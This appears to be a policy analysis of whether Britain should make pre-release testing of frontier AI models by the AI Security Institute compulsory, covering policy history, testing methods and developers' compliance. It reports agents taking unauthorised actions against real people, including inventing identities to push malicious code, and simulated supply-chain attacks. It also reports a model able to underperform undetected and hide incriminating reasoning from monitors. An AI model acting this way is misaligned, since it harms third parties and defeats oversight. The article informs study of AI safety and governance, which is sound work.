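# Should a UK AI clearing house for frontier models be mandatory or voluntary?

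## What a clearing house is and where British policy stands

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the world's most capable artificial intelligence models before the public can use them. Developers share their models voluntarily, and no British law requires them to. Whether Parliament should make this a legal duty became a political question in 2026, the year AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) broke out of test environments and got into government systems. By early December, a committee of MPs had listed the missing legal powers, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) had asked developers to open their models to testers before release, and the business secretary had said that such testing should not become a legal duty.

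Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools because one model can serve many purposes. This makes frontier models hard to review. A model that drafts letters may also find security flaws in a bank's software, so testers have no single intended use to check and must search for dangerous abilities. Frontier models are also hard to define in law, because last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. This hardly matters while testing is voluntary, since AISI and the companies can agree on which models deserve attention. A statute would need a threshold that a company's lawyers could apply, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a score on a test of dangerous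 skills.

The term "clearing house" comes from banking, where it means a central place for banks to settle their claims on one another. Applied to frontier AI, it describes a single national body to which developers submit models for review before release. No official British scheme has that name, and the people debating the idea use other terms. The campaign group ControlAI wants an "independent AI regulator". The policy researcher Oliver Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, asks for "mandatory pre-deployment testing". Prime Minister Andy Burnham talks about "independent verification". "Clearing house" has an advantage over most of these terms because it leaves open whether companies must submit their models.

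In the United States, the term has an official use but a different meaning. The American "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" of June 2026 coordinates work on software flaws that attackers could exploit and the patches that fix them. It concerns AI because AI tools now find such flaws quickly. A clearing house in the British debate would examine the AI models themselves and any safeguards the developer has put around them.

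### Five degrees of compulsion

Calls for a "mandatory" clearing house conflate arrangements that would affect a company very differently. The table lists five arrangements, and "mandatory" can mean any of them except voluntary access.

| Arrangement | What the developer must do | What the reviewing body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Nothing; it decides whether, when and on what terms to share a model | Test what it receives and give advice |
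| Duty to notify | Tell the government about a model before release and supply set information | Read the file and ask questions |
| Compelled access | Hand over a model or information on demand | Test any model it chooses, while the release date stays with the company |
| Compulsory review without a veto | Submit every model the law covers and hold the release until the review ends or a legal deadline passes | Finish its tests first and deliver findings, which the company may overrule |
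| Approval before release | Obtain permission | Refuse, delay or attach conditions |

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, and the model would help a novice break into a hospital's network. Under voluntary access, AISI might never see the model, and if it did, its testers could only warn the company. A duty to notify would at least ensure that officials knew the model was coming, but they would have only the company's own account of it. Compelled access would let testers examine the model, but if testing took five weeks, they would finish two weeks after launch. Compulsory review without a veto would make the company wait until testing finished or a statutory deadline passed. The company could then release the model against advice, but with an adverse finding on record. Only a requirement of approval would let the state block the release.

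Existing proposals sit at different points on this scale. The lightest resemble a register, on which developers would enter information they already hold about a model, without needing a licence. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* describes in more detail what a notification file could contain ("foundation model" is an older term for a large model on which others build products). Developers would describe the model's intended uses, its performance on them and the computing power behind it. They would also report fully on their evaluations, including those for cyber-offence, weapon design and "self-proliferation" (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). Officials would learn who ran each evaluation and under what safeguards, but they would still rely on the developer's results.

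Licensing is at the other end of the range. In a model mandate written for any country, ControlAI proposes that a regulator license frontier developers before, during and after development, under a three-tier system, and prohibit certain capabilities outright, such as unauthorised replication. That goes well beyond a check at release. Ritchie proposes safety requirements for the underlying models, including compulsory testing, and he thinks these could be based largely on principles that most frontier companies have already accepted. He complains that Britain has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models". The comparison is legally fair, though food inspectors have a much clearer idea than AI testers of what counts as a pass.

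The scale also combines two powers that Parliament could grant separately, the right to see a model and the power to stop its release. The Commons committee lists the lack of each as a separate gap. Parliament could require developers to give AISI access to every frontier model, leave ordinary releases alone, and give ministers an emergency power to halt a release. On paper, this is milder than requiring approval before release, but it might have the same effect for the rare dangerous model if the testers were quick enough.

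None of the five automatically covers what a company does with a model before release, either. Developers use new models internally, sometimes for months, and a law triggered only by public release would miss that period. The timing of release matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run them. The developer cannot recall those parameters, whereas it could withdraw or patch a model hosted on its own servers.

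### British policy from Bletchley to December 2026

The present arrangement dates from November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* presents as a landmark commitment to share responsibility for reducing the risks of frontier AI. AISI began work that month under the name AI Safety Institute. It took its current name in early 2025, a change that the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) attributes to a broader mandate covering security as well as safety.

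Sunak's ministers gave the institute no power over companies, and the guidance they issued to companies was not legally binding. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* sets out nine practices for a developer's safety policy. One is to decide in advance what level of risk calls for particular safeguards, and to be ready to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are missing.

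Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The main set was signed in Seoul in May 2024. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the planned bill would put the existing commitments into law and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, meaning a public body that ministers do not run day to day.

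The bill would not have created a clearing house. It would have held companies to their own promises and put the institute at arm's length from ministers, but that independence would not have given the institute a right to see anyone's model. The bill would still have settled whether the law should apply to frontier developers at all, but it never came. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) described Britain as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the United States to address risks. That describes Britain's diplomacy and research better than its law. Britain continued to rely on existing regulators, such as those for competition and for health and safety, each dealing with AI used in its own field. Under such a system an inspector may look at a hospital's diagnostic tool, but nobody has the job of inspecting the general-purpose model it is built on.

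By March 2026 the government no longer seemed to think that AISI lacked anything. Hersey (2026) reported in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that the AI minister thought the institute needed no additional statutory powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Labour's record counts against the claim that it could regulate quickly, since the bill it had promised did not exist twenty months after the election.

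Officials worked on compulsory testing in the last months of Keir Starmer's premiership. Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026 and abolished the science department, which had been drafting the AI bill. Science and innovation now come under a merged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In the same reshuffle, Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet.

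Narayan told Reuters on 3 August that the new government would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing before deployment no longer protected the public sufficiently, according to Sandle's account of the interview. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had just revealed that one of its agents had gone rogue. Narayan defended the voluntary system, saying that AISI had access before deployment to almost every frontier model from Western companies, which no country besides the United States could match.

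His condition is the nearest thing Britain has to a stated test for when to legislate, but it is loose. Voluntary testing could prove insufficient because companies stopped sharing their models. Even if every company shared everything, it could prove insufficient if a developer released a model in which AISI had found a danger, or if a model that AISI had tested and passed caused harm. Narayan told Reuters that he cared about outcomes and did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", which suggests that good access would not satisfy him if the public came to harm. Yet his evidence that the system was working was a figure for access. The qualifier "Western" also excludes the many capable open-weight models that come from China.

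Pressure for a law grew through the autumn. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights discussed having regulators evaluate and test AI systems before they reach the market, in a chapter of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on problems with existing protections. Narayan resisted the pressure at the Labour conference, arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human control, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the copyright claim to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS. Buyers said that Narayan was "overstating the position", because developers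 who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by the owners but are not banned from training models.

Even if Narayan were right about copyright law, his argument would not affect the case for a clearing house. Almost all the models AISI tests come from companies abroad. A review before release would cover what those companies offer to people in Britain, wherever they trained the models.

On 12 October, at Imperial College London, he sounded readier to act. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, adding that the government would not rely on law alone. His model was the factory inspectorate of four men that Parliament created in 1833, after earlier laws on child labour had achieved little because there was no one to enforce them. He concluded that institutions with expertise matter more than new statutes,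 and gave AISI, which has over a hundred technical experts, as an example. His comparison supports having AISI but does not justify denying it powers, because the inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter the mills and AISI has no right of entry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on the goodwill of the frontier laboratories, and they think its access to models before deployment has been under threat.

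In mid-October, with little publicity, the government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. On 18 November, the Commons committee published its report, with recommendations on ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The MPs observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

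On 30 November Burnham told MPs that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had probably used AI tools. He warned that the world had reached a tipping point and that AI development could outpace human control, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He offered four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. He did not commit to new laws, as Khan (2026) stressed in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*. Independent verification could mean what AISI already does or a licensing regime.

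Five days later, at the Doha Forum in Qatar, MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli asked AI companies in both the United States and China to let outside testers examine their models before release. She wanted this to become the norm. Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, quotes her reason: "Released models cannot be recalled." MI6 is tracking the possibility that AI will speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or help attacks on national infrastructure and on the cryptography that protects the economy. Metreweli also said that AISI receives 0.004% of global AI spending. That spending includes the cost of building and running the technology, so the percentage does not show how many testers AISI would need.

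Metreweli's speech gives campaigners for a law some support, but less than the headlines suggested. She asked developers, including Chinese ones whom no British statute would easily reach, for wider voluntary access as a norm, meaning a habit that companies keep because others expect it of them. Her argument about recall, however, supports going beyond voluntary access, because if a mistake at release is permanent, a system that depends on every developer choosing to cooperate has to work every time.

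The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's answer on the BBC the next day, 6 December. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and with it any legal duty of independent testing before release, saying Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) says he opposed unilateral British regulation, which leaves room for rules agreed with other countries.

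Reynolds's position is more firmly against a law than Narayan's was in August. For Narayan, the case for a law depended on whether voluntary testing protects the public. By Reynolds's reasoning, ministers would have a reason not to legislate even if voluntary testing were shown not to protect the public, because Britain could lose its existing access if it passed a law. His answer is also in some tension with the October clause, which the same government had tabled less than two months earlier. If Smith reads the clause correctly, it would allow ministers to test the platforms of those same foreign companies.

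## How the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, and what it has found

In arguing against a law, Reynolds assumes that AISI's current access is worth protecting. The value of that access depends on what testers can learn in the days they have a model and on how the developer responds to their findings.

AISI has tested more than 30 models since November 2023, some before release and others afterwards. One recent review shows the usual timing. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, and AISI published its findings on 1 December.

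### One test, from agreement to publication

A test starts when a developer agrees to share a model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes the institute's first year, sets out what testers need. They want the version that the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. They want to turn the safeguards on and off, train the model further on their own tasks (fine-tuning), and talk to the engineers who know it best. They also ask for the developer's own test results to calibrate theirs.

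The helpful-only version matters because a public model's refusal to help with a cyberattack doesn't show whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards are blocking it. An attacker who gets past those safeguards could use the skill. By 2026 AISI had at least some access of this kind. Its *Incident Report*, on a test that went wrong in July, explains that as a trusted testing partner the institute can disable the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour.

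AISI has no legal right to see a model, keep it for a fifth day, read the company's internal results or insist on a repair, so nobody broke British law when the institute lost access in the autumn of 2026. Ministers have no such rights either. In the Cabinet Office's October announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan asked developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no power to order this.

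To protect developers' secrets, AISI gives a code name to each main company and each pre-deployment exercise, and its staff see only what their role requires. AISI also wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. A company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, and that model's scores would then be a poor measure of its abilities.

AISI does most of its work before the model arrives. It prepares the tests, the scoring rules and the baseline scores of humans or older models. It also drafts the report, including the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder for testers to search the results afterwards for something striking. AISI and its partners spent five months building the simulated network for the November test, which ran for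 four days.

AISI plans to start with quick tests and go deeper only where the results are worrying. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If scores have jumped in a dangerous field, specialists spend another week or two devising their own attacks and examining individual successes and failures. For the largest jumps, teams of experts may work on the model for several weeks, sometimes alongside experiments with human participants. AISI described this process as an ideal it was still working towards. Testing a model at every stage would take a month or more.

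The test methods depend on the danger being tested for. In the simplest cyber tests, an AI agent has to find a piece of data, called a flag, that testers have hidden in a computer system. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent must complete many steps in sequence and recover when one fails.

Biological and chemical misuse is harder to test, because nobody can safely check whether a model would help someone build a weapon. AISI instead tests the model indirectly, by asking it questions about the relevant science. A second AI model marks the answers using criteria written by experts, and human experts mark some of them to check the automatic grader. AISI also runs what it calls human uplift studies, in which people attempt harmless but related tasks, some with the AI model and others with existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring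 what an attacker would gain from the model, but they are too slow to cover every subject.

To test safeguards, experts try to make the model comply with harmful requests, then tell the company what worked. To test autonomy, AISI examines how well a model can do AI research by itself, copy itself, manipulate people and evade attempts to control it.

AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before launch. The company may then fix the model, restrict who can use it, or launch as planned. AISI can also share its findings with allied governments. It did so as early as 2024, when it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed the result to its American counterpart, according to SC Magazine. The public learns of the findings later, if at all. AISI published one of its findings on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, 25 days after OpenAI released the model.

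### What the tests have found

The UK government says AISI's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies account for risk when deciding whether and how to deploy models. The best evidence for this is AISI's testing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. AISI found a dozen or more vulnerabilities that could have allowed biological misuse, and OpenAI fixed them before the release. OpenAI might have found some of these flaws without help, and the count doesn't show how many others remained. Still, a list of specific faults is clearly useful to a company that wants to launch safely.

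Tests of a model's capabilities give a company less to fix. If a model is good at hacking, its developer can add safeguards or limit access, but it cannot easily remove the skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such skills increasingly appear as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A reviewer therefore cannot approve a model just because its developer built it for office work.

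AISI's tests show how fast the cyber capabilities of AI models have advanced. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a test range that imitates a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had left a way through it. AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI responded publicly by urging potential victims to get the basics of security right.

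The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range differs from The Last Ones in having stronger security controls and no planted route in.

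GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs, without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of five hours and $50 are for the fastest run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

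The result has some large caveats. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe what the public can get the model to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists others. No security team was monitoring the network and responding to attacks. The range is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The Zero Energy result is therefore good evidence that these models can work their way through a defended network once they are inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately next time.

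AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched the model, after the test, with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. This does not show that the test caused the changes. OpenAI had already concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework, and had strengthened its protections then. AISI's result supported a rating that OpenAI had reached by itself. Four days is also very little time to design new safeguards, so OpenAI had probably prepared much of the tightening already. The effect on defenders is clearer, since the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

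Another line of findings began by accident in late July 2026, when AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models to compare an old range with a new one. It had left the internet connection open and turned off the developers' filters, as was then common practice. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

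AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. That fraction is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside its limits.

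This was not a pre-deployment review, and it most clearly affected AISI's own practices. The institute had relied on general security monitoring, which caught the activity only after it had begun. It is now adding real-time monitoring of tests, and testers must justify any internet access. OpenAI, which disclosed the AISI case along with other incidents in outside testing, called for the industry and its testers to raise their standards together.

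The incident also led AISI to check, before GPT-6 Astra's release, whether the model would attack outsiders during a cyber evaluation. This time other AI models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, on a smaller set of tests. On the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, telling GPT-6 Astra plainly that anything unlisted was off limits cut the number of attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

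OpenAI's own testing suggested the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers and users intend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's comparison used its employees' coding work, while AISI had placed the model in a hacking exercise with its cyber filters off. For 25 days after the launch, the public had only OpenAI's figure, which gave a much more favourable picture.

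The finding did not stop the release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a new system that monitors the model for unauthorised actions while it uses tools. The company based this system on monitoring it already used internally, so outsiders cannot tell how much AISI's result influenced the decision to add it.

### What testing before release cannot settle

The GPT-5 repairs are a good reason to want testing, but doubling the amount of testing would not necessarily make models twice as safe, and a model that passes may still be unsafe. A change in the law would remove some of the obstacles, but others are scientific.

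A legal power could most easily address limits on testing time. Four days were enough to detect GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to complete Zero Energy because its median solution took less than one day. A model that needed a week would have been recorded as failing. Scores also depend partly on the computing budget. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress as AISI let them process more text, up to the largest amount it tried. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing or different prompts.

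A statute could guarantee a minimum testing period. Without that guarantee, AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier version of the model, which the developer can share sooner. That helps only if the earlier version is close enough to the final one, and AISI regards the definition of "close enough" as an open scientific question.

Parliament could also require developers to provide the helpful-only version of a model, fine-tuning access and internal test results, all of which AISI now gets only if a company agrees. Candid conversation with the company's engineers would be harder to compel, because they could answer every question truthfully without raising an important issue that the testers hadn't asked about.

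However much access testers have, failing to find danger does not prove that there is none. A single success shows that a model can do something, while a run of failures is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model had a one-in-five chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, it would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. If an agent did something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 122 runs would miss it almost 99% of the time, but a popular product would do it every day.

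Different testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra before release and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts tested it on a hardened operating system, and within 12 hours it had found an unknown flaw and used it to gain privileges it should not have had. The two teams used different targets and tools, so both results could be correct. But Irregular's result alone might have looked reassuring.

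In its early account, AISI judged the science too immature for outside tests to certify a system as safe, and it presents the Zero Energy results as a lower bound on what the models can do. OpenAI added a similar warning to its GPT-6 Astra report six days after launch, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. These caveats matter more where a company needs approval to launch, because a finding of no problems then becomes permission, and the public may take it as an assurance that the testers never gave. A reviewer that only gives advice can say that it found nothing in the time it had.

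A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI said this was the main limitation of its September simulations, since GPT-6 Astra may have noticed that its environment was artificial. A model might behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it treats the exercise as a game. The targets in the July incident were real, but AISI could not be certain whether or when the agents understood that.

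Deliberate underperformance would be more serious, because it could make a dangerous model look weak. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing. OpenAI pushed the model to evade detection in these experiments, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. The same document reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A law could give AISI the right to read that reasoning, but the right would be less useful if the reasoning revealed less.

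More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise, but they can put people at risk. In July, agents had an open internet connection and could deceive real people. Simulating everything removed that danger but left AISI less sure that the behaviour was genuine. Testing more models in more realistic settings would add to the risk unless containment also improved. Legal powers over developers would not improve it, because AISI itself was responsible for the weak containment.

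Finally, a test covers only one version of a model. OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 Astra it launched had tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. Later changes can also make a product riskier. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a section to its safety report about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Such agents can do things that a model answering one question at a time cannot. The law could help by requiring a company to seek a new review whenever it adds major tools to a model or retrains it.

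Such a duty would not cover the new ways that outside researchers and users keep finding to get more out of a finished model, including some its developer never anticipated. A developer can respond to these discoveries if it hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights. AISI can download and test open-weight models without anyone's agreement, but by then attackers can download them too. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests in 2025, and the gap had narrowed in its later tests.

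## Whether companies have kept to voluntary testing

No company promised in either the Bletchley testing statement of 2023 or the Seoul commitments of 2024 to give AISI a model before release. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are a list of values. A developer can therefore release a model without first giving it to AISI and still keep its commitments, and several have done so.

### What developers promised

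On the second day of the Bletchley summit, government leaders discussed testing with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers. They agreed that frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, according to the chair's summary, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). Developers accepted responsibility for safety testing, and governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries".

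Those last words matter for Britain because almost all frontier models come from elsewhere. Read literally, they mean that the US government would be responsible for testing American models and would share the results with Britain where it could do so safely. The summary adds that governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed in their countries, so it does not prevent British testing. But it contains no promise by any company to submit a model to Britain.

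Other accounts of Bletchley describe a stronger agreement. In its press release, the UK government presented it as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models are safe. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment. If so, they made that commitment outside the published statement.

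The Seoul commitments are more detailed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed in May 2024. Each company promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. This is a serious promise, though each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

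The promise about outside testing is much weaker. Companies "should consider" the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, or other bodies that government deems appropriate. None of the original sixteen signatories has its headquarters in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory was Google. So for an American company, AISI qualifies either as one independent evaluator among many or as a body that the US government considers appropriate.

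Signatories also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models, so a company could keep this promise by reporting that no outsiders take part.

The Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text with participants in confidential talks. None of the ten headline principles mentions testing by a government. The closest are that prudence at the frontier is common sense and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.

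The drafters did not intend the principles as a review scheme either. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. It is also unclear which companies have committed themselves. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signatories, while the Ditchley Foundation lists their staff among those who contributed. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that the principles carry no penalties and that nobody checks whether companies follow them. Their practical use may be that critics can later quote them to a company.

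Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

### The record up to 2025

The voluntary system started badly. In late April 2024, almost six months after Bletchley, three of the four developers that had reportedly agreed to provide their models for testing before release had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. AISI was new, and the companies may have had practical reasons for the delay. They also had no deadline, since the published statement did not contain the promise. By that summer, Anthropic had given AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch.

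Studies of compliance mostly measure what companies publish. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, when twenty had signed the Seoul commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded sixteen companies on an earlier set of American pledges, which included outside security testing before release. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The grades were based on public disclosures, so a company that tested thoroughly but wrote little about it would score badly. These figures are decent evidence that companies vary a great deal in how seriously they take a pledge, but weak evidence of how often AISI gets a model in time to test it.

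The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is more informative, because the dates are known. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. According to Time magazine, which first reported the letter, Google published a model card (a short document on a model's abilities and safety tests) 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. It did not add details of specific tests until 28 April, and it mentioned outside testers without naming them. The parliamentarians objected to the delay and to Google's silence about whether any government had tested the model.

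Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by AISI and other outside testers. In April, one of its managers had said the safety report was missing because the March version was experimental. But Google also told Time that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it in March.

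Google has a good defence on testing, because the Seoul commitments did not require it to give AISI anything before or after release. Its defence on transparency is weaker, because signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and explain how outsiders were involved, and for a month Google did little of either. But the commitments set no deadline, so Google could argue that reporting late still met them.

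For a clearing house, when AISI got access matters more than the breach itself. The public had Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI did, yet Google could still truthfully say that AISI had tested it. Any count of models that AISI has "tested" can therefore include some that it saw too late to affect the launch. Google also called the public version "experimental", so a law on pre-deployment review would need to treat a model as released once outsiders can use it, whatever the company calls that version.

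### The models AISI did not get in autumn 2026

No government is reported to have pushed Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had seen it. The failures of 2026 were different, because by then the US government had begun to control who could use new American models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described this in July. In June, the US government had put temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users.

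On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) draws on the Financial Times to report that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Only approved US organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office did not complain publicly and said AISI continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

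AISI had good reason to want access to this model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cyber evaluations had made the company less certain. METR tested the model externally, and its conclusions about whether the model could speed up AI research were consistent with Anthropic's.

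AISI could presumably still use the same underlying model as an ordinary customer, because Anthropic released it to the public as Claude Fable 5.1. But that version had stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and it was no substitute for one with the safeguards turned off.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1, and AISI had tested Astra before its release. For a few weeks it looked as though OpenAI was cooperating and Anthropic had stopped. Kelly (2026) reported fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

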